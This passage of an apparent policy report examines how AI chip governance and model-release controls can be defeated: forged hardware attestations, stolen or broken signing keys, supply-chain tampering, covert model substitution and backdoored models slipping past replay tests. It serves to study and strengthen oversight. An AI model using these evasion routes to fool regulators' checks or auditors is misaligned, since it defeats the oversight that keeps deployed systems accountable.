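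Chip governance reverses these roles. The regulator wants evidence about a developer, and the developer often owns the machine. Such an owner has routine physical access and employs people who are good with hardware, and $1,000 is trivial next to the price of the server. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks, which let strangers join from anywhere if their attestation looks valid.

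The number of machines doesn't protect the regulator much either. Ansari's point that editing thousands of chips one by one is uneconomic assumes a specialised laboratory, whereas TEE.fail needs only a memory slot and some time. If each server took a technician an hour, 1,000 servers would take about 25 working weeks. Whistleblowers and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing work on that scale, but a company that trains frontier models could easily afford it.

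Treating physical attacks as out of scope is partly a commercial choice. In December 2025 AMD released mitigations for a different physical attack, even though AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes it as outside the threat model. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to the press release in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal chips are specialised devices, whereas TEE.fail attacks server processors.

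The makers may be able to do little for existing servers, though. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change the encryption circuitry. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the more resistant version for personal computers, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

### Forging a statement without stealing the key

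Attackers can sometimes get a false statement signed without stealing the key. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory device, built from $159 of parts, that silently discards some of the processor's writes. The processor can check that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so it reads old data as if it were new. The team used this to overwrite the record of what software a virtual machine had started with. Intel's trusted firmware then produced a validly signed statement containing the false record.

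This is the hardware equivalent of a deceived signer. It also removes some drawbacks of TEE.fail, which needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down. The new device runs at full speed, and someone with physical access to the server can install it in minutes. After that, the attack is entirely in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list insiders, supply-chain tampering and law enforcement orders as ways to get that access, but a developer who owns the server already has it.

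*Mior* (2026) describes how to attack AMD's equivalent without a special memory device. The attacker must control the server's start-up software and its hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, and must have a plug-in device such as a graphics card. The attacker misdirects memory traffic during start-up, which leaves some protections switched off. A malicious machine can then obtain an attestation describing a harmless one. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a related test that read and changed a protected machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team tested one processor model and thinks two older generations may also be vulnerable.

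This attack falls within AMD's threat model, which treats both the start-up software and the hypervisor as untrusted. AMD listed a firmware fix dated August 2026 and planned to send server makers the full platform update in December. The same article covers Skyfall, a software attack that reads secrets left behind in the processor and recovered a disk-encryption key in a laboratory test. The team paused the protected machine at the right moment to make this easier, but they also describe a way to do it without the pause.

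Fixes of this kind help a regulator only if the attestation truthfully states which firmware is running. AMD's design tries to ensure this by giving each firmware version its own key. The chip starts with a root secret, *s*₂₅₅, and computes

*s*ᵢ₋₁ = hash(*s*ᵢ)

repeatedly, so the value for version *v* comes after 255 − *v* rounds. Anyone with the value for version 10 can compute the one for version 9, but going up to version 11 would mean reversing the hash. A thief who breaks old firmware therefore gets only old keys, and a verifier who insists on the new version stays safe.

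The scheme fails if the root secret itself leaks. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted it from an AMD Milan processor using only software, and could then forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the method depended on an earlier flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that flaw as mitigated in 2021 and impossible to exploit on modern firmware.

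That answer works if the owner wants to be secure and installs the update. An owner who wants to cheat can load the old firmware, extract the secret and then sign as the newest version. Shen and Qin assume that an owner can downgrade the firmware in this way, which fits AMD's stated threat model. An up-to-date attestation from a Milan chip in a suspect's possession therefore no longer proves much.

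### A stolen key at Microsoft

*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, examines the theft of a Microsoft signing key. A China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used the key to forge the digital tokens that show a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let tokens signed with it also open the email of governments and companies.

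Security staff at the US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. In June 2023 they noticed unusual access to mailboxes, using detailed logs that cost extra at the time and an alert they had written themselves. By then the group had been reading email for about a month with forged tokens that passed every signature check. It reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took around 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

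Microsoft had stopped accepting the key by early July, less than three weeks after the State Department's report. That ended the forgery, but the group still had the emails it had taken. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021, but it had paused replacing such keys manually after the process contributed to a large outage. The Board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

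### Defences and their limits

A hardware security module is a device that stores a key and signs on request without releasing it. This prevents copying, so an intruder who loses access to the network also loses the ability to sign. Until then, an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module can request signatures like any other user, and those forged signatures remain valid after the intruder is gone. A module that signs only after a person has read the message on a separate screen is safer. It suits a rule file that changes every few months better than a log that needs sealing every second.

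Short-lived keys limit the damage from thefts that nobody notices. If a key lasts 30 days and someone steals it at a random moment, it has 15 days left on average. The Microsoft key still worked after seven years. Organisations keep keys short-lived by replacing them regularly, which is called rotation, and the Microsoft case suggests automating it. Rotation does not remove a thief who is still in the network and can steal the next key. Each new key also needs a certificate signed by a longer-lived key, which becomes the better target.

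Separation of duties, in which different people propose, approve and sign a change, is the main protection against a dishonest official. Requiring several separate keys makes it harder to get around. Separation of duties protects less against coercion by a government with authority over all the signers, and it doesn't protect at all against a thief with a copy of the key if the approvals exist only on paper.

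Revoking a key means announcing that it is no longer valid. This works only if someone has discovered the theft, and only once the announcement reaches the machines that check signatures. A gate that can't reach the revocation list has to either stop or carry on without checking it. In chip governance, the owner may control the network connection and has a strong incentive to block the announcement. Expiry is more reliable there because it needs no message. If FlexHEG devices had to install an update every three months or stop working, as Petrie and colleagues suggest, no device would accept a key for more than three months after its revocation.

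Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes how attestation can recover from a flaw. Intel issues new signed components, which verifiers can then require. This is a sensible response to a software bug, but the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from fully updated machines. The remaining option is to revoke the keys of individual processors, which requires knowing which ones an attacker has compromised.

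Many operators now try to verify where a machine is and who runs it. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate for its processor's unique identity number. A verifier checks that this number matches the one in the attestation, and the check adds about five milliseconds. A key stolen from another machine fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to a different number. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate immediately, without waiting for the manufacturer. Intel offers a similar system, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers.

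Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. The method is therefore useful when a neutral party houses the server, such as an accredited laboratory running a safety test on its own premises. If the server were in the developer's data centre, the method would confirm only that the party being checked has physical control of it. Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several organisations maintain a shared register of processors and their locations, and members see the machines in person. This is slower and more expensive, but closer to what rival states would need.

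### Which old signatures to trust

After a key is revoked, verifiers know to reject new signatures, but not which old ones to trust. Suppose the laboratory in the release example last confirmed on 1 March that its key was safe, by checking the module and matching every signature to a real test. On 1 September it learns that someone has stolen the key, but not when. Rejecting everything the key ever signed would withdraw approval from models that passed their tests. Accepting everything dated before September would be worse, because the date is part of the signed message and a thief can write any date.

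The laboratory therefore needs independent evidence of when each signature existed. A time-stamping service can provide it by using its own key to sign the document's hash together with the current time. A checkpoint held by an outsider also works if the log contained the signature when the outsider received the checkpoint. With such evidence, the laboratory can sort the old passes as follows.

| Independent evidence | Treatment |
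|---|---|
| The signature existed by 1 March | Trust it |
| It existed at some point between 1 March and 1 September | Treat it as doubtful and look for other proof |
| No independent evidence of its date | Treat it as doubtful, even if it is dated January |
| It first appeared after 1 September | Reject it |

If the theft was equally likely on any day in the interval, the chance that the key had leaked by 1 May is 61/184, or about a third. By 1 August it is 153/184, or 83%. The chance that a particular pass is forged also depends on how many forgeries the thief made. Still, the rising chance of a leak is a reason to retest the most recent passes first, adjusting the order for how dangerous each model would be if untested. A retest takes days of work, but a forged pass may leave an untested model in use.

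A separate record of what the laboratory signed would resolve most of these cases without any dates. Any pass that matches an entry is genuine, and any pass that doesn't is suspect, provided the thief could not write to the record. The regulator can also have the serving computers accept only passes that appear in a public log. A thief would then have to publish each forgery to use it, and the laboratory could spot it by reading the log. This is probably the best available defence against an undetected theft. It fails against a dishonest lawful keyholder, who can add a matching entry to the laboratory's record.

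Cryptography can also protect old signatures directly. Bellare and Miner, in *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme* (1999), describe signing keys that change at fixed intervals through a one-way step, while the public key stays the same. The signer deletes each old key, so someone who steals the June key can sign for June and later but not for May. AMD's chain does the opposite and protects new keys from the theft of old ones. A forward-secure scheme would protect the laboratory's signatures from before March without a time-stamping service, as long as the laboratory had deleted the old keys. Signatures from between March and September would remain in doubt.

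Trust in attestations is harder to restore. A regulator may hold six months of statements that a cluster ran only approved training jobs, all signed by processors whose keys may have leaked, and nobody can rerun those months to check. If an attack requires opening the server, physical seals can help show when it happened. If an inspector finds the seals intact in March and broken in June, the statements up to the March inspection are still good evidence. Inspections every three months would limit the doubt to about three months of records. But an attack like Mior breaks no seal, so every statement since the owner first ran the vulnerable firmware would be in doubt.

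## When the cryptography itself is broken

A laboratory whose key has been stolen can revoke it and generate another, but this works only if the underlying algorithm is still secure. If somebody finds a practical way to compute private keys from public ones, a new key of the same type and size is no safer than the old one. A hardware security module doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only the public key, and every gate that checks signatures holds a copy.

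Such a break exposes every key of that type at once, including the keys of people who made no mistake. An attacker can also compute a key that the laboratory retired years ago and use it to sign a forged safety test dated 2024. A time stamp would expose the forgery only if the time-stamping service used a different algorithm, because otherwise the attacker could forge the time stamp too. An outsider's checkpoint is better evidence, because comparing it with the log relies on the hash function rather than signatures.

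Hash functions can also break, usually first through collisions, in which an attacker constructs two files with the same hash. A collision is enough for an attack when the attacker supplies the file for signing, although it doesn't let the attacker match a file that somebody else has already made. Under the release rule, the developer supplies the weights, so a developer able to produce collisions could prepare two models with the same hash, submit the harmless one for testing, and release the other with the same signed pass.

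### Flame

Flame was espionage malware that researchers discovered in 2012, mainly on computers in the Middle East. Its makers used a hash collision to sign software as Microsoft without stealing a Microsoft key. A Microsoft licensing service that still used an old hash function, MD5, issued them an ordinary certificate. They had prepared a second certificate with the same hash but without the first one's restrictions, so Microsoft's signature was valid for both. Flame could then spread across a local network disguised as a Windows update.

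The weakness was already known. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had published MD5 collisions in 2004, and in 2008 another team used a collision to forge the certificate of a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for websites' keys. But one overlooked service kept using MD5. Within about a week of Flame's discovery, Microsoft withdrew trust in the certificates involved by sending an update to Windows computers, a fix that would not work for a chip that checks signatures in fixed circuitry, because the circuitry cannot be updated.

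### The findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026), the US codebreaking and cybersecurity agency, announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. It told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. The NSA, the White House cyber office and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, judged in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Anthropic backed the call for a faster move the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

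On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) added that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so patching software would not remove them. They do not affect the post-quantum standards published by NIST, the US standards institute. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

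Neither the companies nor the government has named the weakened algorithms. Based on indirect evidence, outsiders mostly suspect elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) noted that the NSA's list of algorithms operators should look for included these curves but not RSA or the larger 384-bit curve. The next day, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, a very common 256-bit curve. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from such an authority, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026).

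This is suggestive, but Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256 (Martin 2026, *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*). The NSA's list also has an innocent explanation, since none of the algorithms on it is approved for US national security systems anyway (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was at risk too (Ma 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

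An attack might still be very expensive even after a break is confirmed. Cryptographers measure strength in bits of security, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) reports an unconfirmed rumour that a new attack cuts a 256-bit curve from 128 bits of security to 85. That would make breaking the curve about nine trillion times easier, but Cook still estimates the cost at around $100 million, give or take a factor of ten.

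If breaking a key cost about $100 million, attackers would target the most valuable keys first. Nobody would pay that much to forge one server's attestation when the equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than $1,000. But a rival state might well pay it for the key that licenses every AI chip in a country.

### Short RSA keys

RSA became somewhat weaker in September 2026, though nobody found a new flaw in it. The public record for factoring, the problem whose difficulty protects RSA keys, had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on GPUs, chips also used to train AI models.

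Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes roughly 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, by the usual formula for the best published method. Weis concluded that many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets could now break 1,024-bit keys. Those organisations include the AI developers that governance rules are supposed to bind, so a gate or chip that still accepts such keys offers little protection against them. A longer key of the same type does help here, since by the same formula a 2,048-bit key takes about a billion times as much work to break as a 1,024-bit one.

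### Algorithms built into chips

Petrie's off-switch has fixed public keys and, as Ansari describes, compact circuitry that checks ECDSA signatures. Replacing the algorithm would therefore mean replacing the chip. No official body has said that ECDSA is among the weakened algorithms, and a flaw limited to 256-bit curves would matter only if the blocks used such a curve. But any algorithm built into a chip's circuitry would pose the same problem if it later failed.

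If the licence algorithm did fail, owners could forge licences and run their chips indefinitely. The regulator could stop issuing genuine licences, but this would disable only the chips of owners who had not forged licences.

Existing security chips have a milder version of the problem. Garrett (2026) reports in *What do we do with keys?* that most trusted platform modules more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. The supposedly unbreakable gate in *Governable AI* depends on a module of this kind. Garrett adds that a weak key in hardware may still be safer than a strong key on a disk, as long as breaking the algorithm costs more than the tens of thousands of dollars it takes to extract a key from the module.

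The NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, and advises operators to plan for replacing equipment. Replacing AI chips would be slow. The table shows a timeline for an off-switch chip using today's ECDSA, based on the development and deployment times Ansari cites. The timeline assumes design work starts in January 2027 and each chip stays in service for five years.

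| Stage | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Development ends (18 months or 4 years) | July 2028 | January 2031 |
| Enough chips are in use (4 more years) | July 2032 | January 2035 |
| Chips installed at that point retire (5 more years) | July 2037 | January 2040 |

Matishak and Martin report that a US executive order requires high-value systems to use post-quantum signatures by 2031. Even in the fast case, some of these chips would still be running more than five years after that deadline. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that purchases for new national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, so the US government could not buy these chips for those systems.

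A break after deployment would be worse. Designing and distributing replacement chips would take five and a half years on the fast estimates, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves about seven months to change their own systems. Engineers might redesign the signature circuitry alone more quickly, but owners would still have to buy and install new chips, and those profiting from forged licences would have a strong incentive to delay.

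### Making the algorithm replaceable

Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm or key in a deployed system without replacing the system. In an enforcement gate, a replacement could go as follows:

1. The operators record every place where the system uses the old algorithm, including firmware checks and certificates.
2. They install code for the new algorithm and add it to a signed list of the algorithms that the gate accepts.
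3. The authorities sign the rule file, software and certificates again with new keys.
4. The operators remove the old algorithm from the list on every gate.

The protection starts only at the fourth step. Until then, an attacker can ignore the new algorithm and forge a signature with the old one. Valsorda similarly notes that a system stays vulnerable as long as it accepts even one weak root of trust.

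Hardware needs spare room for a post-quantum signature algorithm. A public key on a 256-bit curve is 64 bytes, while one for ML-DSA-87, the general-purpose signature algorithm in the NSA's post-quantum suite, is 2,592 bytes. At about one transistor per stored bit, that key alone would use half of the roughly 40,000 transistors in one of Petrie's blocks. A designer could store only the key's hash, but the block would still need the circuitry to check the signature.

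*Hybrid signatures* protect against choosing the wrong replacement algorithm. The signer signs each message with an old algorithm and a new one, and the gate requires both signatures, so a forger has to break both algorithms. A gate that accepted either signature would be only as strong as the weaker algorithm. But requiring both means that a bug in either check can make the gate reject a genuine message.

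The case for hybrids grew slightly stronger in late November 2026, when Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged that the work did not threaten cryptography in use. Anthropic says the research is unrelated to the weaknesses announced in December.

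Roots of trust can use *hash-based signatures*, which avoid both lattices and elliptic curves. In the simplest version, the signer generates 256 pairs of secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each number. To sign a message, the signer hashes it to get 256 bits and reveals one number from each pair, the first for a 0 and the second for a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare the results with the published hashes. To sign a different message, a forger would need some of the unrevealed numbers, and finding them would mean reversing the hash function.

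Each set of secrets is safe for only one signature, because a second would reveal more of the secrets. Practical schemes therefore combine many one-time keys under a single short public key. Stern (2026) presents the NSA's suite, which includes two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. The largest single LMS key allows about 33.5 million signatures. That is enough for quarterly firmware updates, but a log that needed a signature every second would use it up in 13 months. The signer must also keep a reliable count of the one-time keys used, because a signing device restored from an old backup could use the same secrets twice.

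### Saving the old records

A new algorithm protects only new signatures. To protect old records, the laboratory can time-stamp them again while their signatures are still trustworthy. It gathers its past test results, with their signatures and existing time stamps, and computes one hash over the whole collection with a current hash function. A time-stamping service then stamps that hash using a sound algorithm. If nobody could yet forge the old signatures on the date of the new time stamp, the break gives no reason to doubt them.

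One time stamp can cover millions of records, so the process takes few resources. The laboratory has to repeat it before the newer algorithm also fails. It must hash the original files each time, because an old list of hashes is only as reliable as the old hash function.

Records need to be time-stamped before anyone can break the cryptography, but that date is hard to know. After a break, an attacker can forge a record with a past date and have it time-stamped along with the genuine ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said exactly when they made their discoveries, and Soghoian raises the possibility, without evidence, that the NSA already knew. A time stamp from December 2026 would be good evidence that an ordinary company did not forge a record, but weaker evidence that a state did not, because a state might have found the weakness years earlier.

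No similar repair exists for encryption. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. If one of them copied a model's encrypted weights in transit, switching to a better algorithm would protect later transfers but not that copy.

### The update path as a target

Any mechanism that can install a better algorithm can also be used to weaken security. An attacker who controlled the updates could add their own key, replace the signature check with one that accepts everything, or restore a broken algorithm. A chip without an update path avoids these attacks, but its cryptography can't be repaired if it is broken.

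The update also needs a signature. If the gate verifies updates with the broken algorithm, an attacker can forge the regulator's signature, and whoever installs an update first can lock the other out. Updates therefore need a signature algorithm that is unlikely to fail together with the others. A reasonable compromise is to fix a hash-based root of trust in the hardware, use it only for updates, and let everything beneath it change. A version counter that can only go up would stop an attacker from reinstalling old software.

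Soghoian expects a rushed migration to cost more than a planned one and thinks it could take down important systems. If a gate fails closed, a faulty update would stop permitted work just as an attack would. Operators can reduce that risk by testing the change on a few machines first, but the old algorithm stays in use while they test.

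## Tampering with models, rule files and hardware

An attacker who has no key and can't break the algorithm can sometimes still change what the key protects. Tampering means altering an artefact the enforcement system relies on, such as a model's weights, a rule file, the gate's software or a chip. It also includes making the system check one artefact and then use another.

The usual defence is a signed hash. If a file's hash matches the signed one, and the key and the algorithm are sound, the file is identical to the one that somebody signed. Under the release rule, the regulator can conclude from a match that the developer holds the model the laboratory tested. A match doesn't show that the model is safe, that nobody altered the training data or the laboratory's tools beforehand, or that customers are getting their answers from that model.

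The signer of a model has to list the hash of every file in it and sign the list. Developers usually split the weights of a large model across many files, and the model's behaviour also depends on smaller files, such as the settings and the tokeniser, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. An attacker can change any file missing from the list without invalidating the signature.

### Changes after signing

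If someone edits the weights after the laboratory has signed them, any computer that compares the hashes will detect the change. This protection fails if no computer makes the comparison. Customers who use a model over the internet can't make it because they never hold the weights. The developer's servers can, but a developer who wants to cheat can remove the check from its own software. The comparison therefore has to run somewhere the developer doesn't control, such as a TEE or an independent gate.

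A *bill of materials* extends the signed list to everything that went into a model. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a prototype platform that trains models for its users and writes the bill itself, so nobody has to rely on the developer's description. Users upload a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform records these inputs, the software environment, the computing resources used, and the resulting model with its performance figures and logs. It hashes the files and signs the record, so anyone with the platform's public key can check them.

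Writing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. The main drawback is inflexibility, because the prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from training a frontier model. Vandendriessche and colleagues sort the threats into five classes and acknowledge gaps in each.

| Threat | Main defence | What could still get through |
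|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Format checks and safe loading of model files | Poisoned data in a valid format; malicious logic hidden in a model file |
| Altered training process | Isolated containers with few privileges; a compulsory record for every job | An escape from the container; a platform flaw that lets a job skip the record |
| Altered outputs | Hashes, signatures and restricted storage | Anything signed with a stolen platform key |
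| Unauthorised access | An outside login service | An intruder with a compromised login, since the platform raises no alerts |
| Unknown platform flaws | Regular scans for known vulnerabilities | Undiscovered flaws and backdoors, which are out of scope |

The prototype signs every record with the same key pair, so theft of the private key would cast doubt on all of them. The records also leave out a hash of the platform's own code, which Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding. Without it, an altered platform could sign false records that look normal.

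### Changes before signing

A signature does not detect changes made before signing. If an attacker slips poisoned examples into the training data before it is hashed, the dataset and the model will still have correct hashes and a valid bill of materials. Harmful data can also get in without an attacker. Vandendriessche and colleagues cite a Stanford investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a large public dataset. A hash of that dataset would have been accurate but would not have revealed the images. Once they were found, a regulator could have used the hash to find every model trained on the dataset.

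*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a certificate containing the hash of an audit package, which includes the test results, supporting documents and reasons for approval, so that nobody could later replace a document unnoticed. Before scoring a system, the software would check that the required evidence is present, correctly hashed and internally consistent. Saparning thinks this would prevent "paper compliance", but that seems too strong, because a test report invented before submission would still have a valid hash.

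### Valid records on malicious software

In May 2026 attackers got malicious software past a check of this kind. They targeted TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript libraries distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. The malware stole cloud credentials and other secrets. Each package carried a valid provenance record, a signed statement of which source code and build process had produced it.

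SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used standard for such records, traced why the check passed. TanStack's automated build system gave an outsider's proposed code change more trust than it should have when running it. That code left altered files in storage shared with the official release process. When the next release used those files, the attackers' code took the short-lived credential that identifies the release process and used it to publish the packages.

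The record accurately listed the expected repository, build service and release process, because the genuine process had produced the packages while running the attackers' code. Even a stricter rule that accepted only TanStack's expected builder would have let the packages through.

The weakness was in the build service. npm's records meet only Level 2 of the SLSA standard, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record, although several reports said they met Level 3. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot alter files used by another or reach the signing secrets. The SLSA project argues that this would have blocked the attack. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the conclusion follows directly from the requirements. Level 3 still doesn't establish that the source code isn't malicious, and it doesn't cover the faulty setting that let the outsider's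 code run.

The best clue, which was outside the record, was that new packages appeared even though TanStack's own tests had caught a problem and made both release runs that published malware fail. SLSA estimates that an alert for packages published by failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes.

The malware spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, and reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the affected code repositories contained the certificates used to sign its apps. The company found no altered software and no misuse of the certificates, but replaced them. It had already begun to introduce protective settings, including a minimum age for new packages, but the two devices had not yet received them. A minimum age delays urgent fixes as well as malware,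 but it works even when the malware has a valid signature, because it gives other people time to discover the problem.

GitHub, which owns npm, changed many default settings between March and July 2026 to disrupt such attacks (*GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing*, InfoQ, 2026). In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance. In October, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) described a flaw that let anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name publish to the packages that trusted it. GitHub says it has fixed the flaw.

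Attackers who controlled the regulator's build system could alter the enforcement gate while it was being built. The regulator would sign the altered gate, and every machine would load it. The best defence is for independent parties to build the gate from the same source on their own machines and compare the results bit for bit. An attack on one build system would then show up as a difference, provided the source was clean and the build process always gave the same output.

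Rebuilding a frontier model in this way would cost as much as training it did. Ansari describes a cheaper method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and logs the data used in between. An inspector then reruns a few segments to check that each produces the next saved version. The method needs more research, and it can only detect lies about the training. If the developer trains on poisoned data and logs it truthfully, every segment will pass.

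### Swaps between check and use

A gate can check an approved file and then run a different one. If the program reads the weights once to compute the hash and again to load them, someone can swap the file between the two reads. Loading the model into protected memory, then hashing and running that same copy, prevents this swap. However, the hash only covers the model as it was when loaded, so an attacker who can write to memory can still change it afterwards.

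A model is easier to swap when it runs on somebody else's servers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that the text a customer receives doesn't prove which model wrote it. It cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers statistically inconsistent with the reference weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found widespread substitution, including a "GPT-5" that appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

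Under the release rule, a developer could get a cautious model approved and serve another one under the same name. Attestation could tie the answers to the approved weights, but *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* notes that most commercial model services don't offer it. Without it, auditors must infer the model from its answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy using eight questions. But it also cites a study that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions. Providers can hide the differences between related models by adding instructions or editing the answers, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026).

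A provider can also swap in another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies substitution in a small share of requests as the hard case to detect, because it saves money while leaving most answers genuine. Honest providers also differ in their settings and software, so an unusual answer does not prove cheating.

Suppose a provider sends 1% of requests to a cheaper model. An auditor who sends 300 prompts has a 95% chance of reaching the cheaper model at least once, but still has to recognise its answers. If the auditor's test wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, 300 prompts would produce about three flags for an honest provider and about six for the cheating one. The auditor would need more than 1,500 prompts to tell the two providers apart reliably.

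*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* sets out a stronger test for auditors who can run the declared model themselves. They rerun it on recorded prompts and compare the text with the original answers. If *n* randomly chosen prompts all pass, the auditor can say with confidence 1 − α that the served model fails on at most

1 − α^(1/*n*)

of similar prompts. With 200 prompts and 99% confidence, the limit is 2.3%. A backdoor that responds only to one secret phrase could stay far below that.

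In the paper's experiments, the test still caught about 99% of models with implanted backdoors, because the extra training had also changed their ordinary answers. These backdoors may have been unusually crude. The backdoored models' answers matched the original model's in only 5.7% of character positions on average, compared with 11.4% for models from different companies. The paper leaves open whether the test would catch stealthier backdoors.

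A model that has not been replaced can also fail the test. With the randomness setting at zero, repeated answers matched in 98.7% of positions for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 16.9% for Kimi K2.5. At the best threshold for this measure, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to 43% for a single comparison. The formula requires every comparison to pass, and an unreplaced model whose answers vary would rarely pass 200 in a row.

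An AI system can change even if the provider doesn't replace the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* gives the example of a service that keeps the label "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" while its configuration changes. The provider can truthfully say the model is the same, but earlier safety tests may no longer describe the system.

### New tools under an old certificate

Suppose an agent holds a certificate for writing code and running tests, and then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent can now reach the internet, but an ordinary identity check still passes because neither the model nor the certificate has changed.

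*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* proposes to make the tools part of the certificate. For each tool, the issuer records an identifier, a version number, the permissions and a hash of the code. The issuer then puts the entries in a standard order and computes

*H* = SHA-256(list of all tools).

The certificate contains *H*. Whenever the agent requests access to something, the gate hashes the current list and compares the result with *H*. Adding a tool changes the hash, and so does replacing code without changing its name or version number. Access then stops until a person or organisation approves a new certificate. The list doesn't include the agent's conversations and memory, so ordinary use doesn't invalidate the certificate.

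The check takes little computing time. Hashing a list of ten tools took about 5 microseconds on an Apple M2 computer. All the governance steps together, including a log entry, took about 0.62 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical tool call. In a test with five agents making real model calls, governance added about 10 milliseconds to a minute of work.

The framework detected all seven attacks staged in that test, including an added tool, a tool with altered code, and an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 although its certificate specified Claude Sonnet 4. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. But the framework was designed to catch these attacks. The certificate identifies the model by provider, name and version, not by a hash of its weights. When an agent declared the right model and secretly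 returned an attacker's text, only the replay test caught it.

The hash is less informative for some tools. If a tool's code is secret, the framework hashes only its public description, so the supplier can change the code without changing the hash. A tool that runs arbitrary code also has a stable hash, but the hash does not show what code the agent will run. To reduce the number of new certificates, the paper suggests approving ranges of versions, such as any compatible update to a search tool, but a malicious update could fall within an approved range.

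The framework also needs a source for the current list of tools. A gate that handles every tool call can detect which tools the agent uses. But in the framework's privacy-preserving version, the agent hashes its own list, so a compromised agent might hash the approved list while using other tools.

Saparning would certify the whole deployment: the model, its data, the actions it may take, the human oversight, the shutdown controls and the intended use. It would therefore cover the case of a hospital that keeps an approved model but removes the doctor who reviewed its advice. The authority could revoke the certificate after such a change, but someone would have to notice it first, because a hash can't show that a doctor has stopped reading the output.

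### Altered chips

Nobody can hash a chip's circuits. A chip can report the hash of its firmware, but its circuits produce that report, so a chip with altered circuits could report any hash. Regulators therefore also need physical evidence that the circuits are unaltered.

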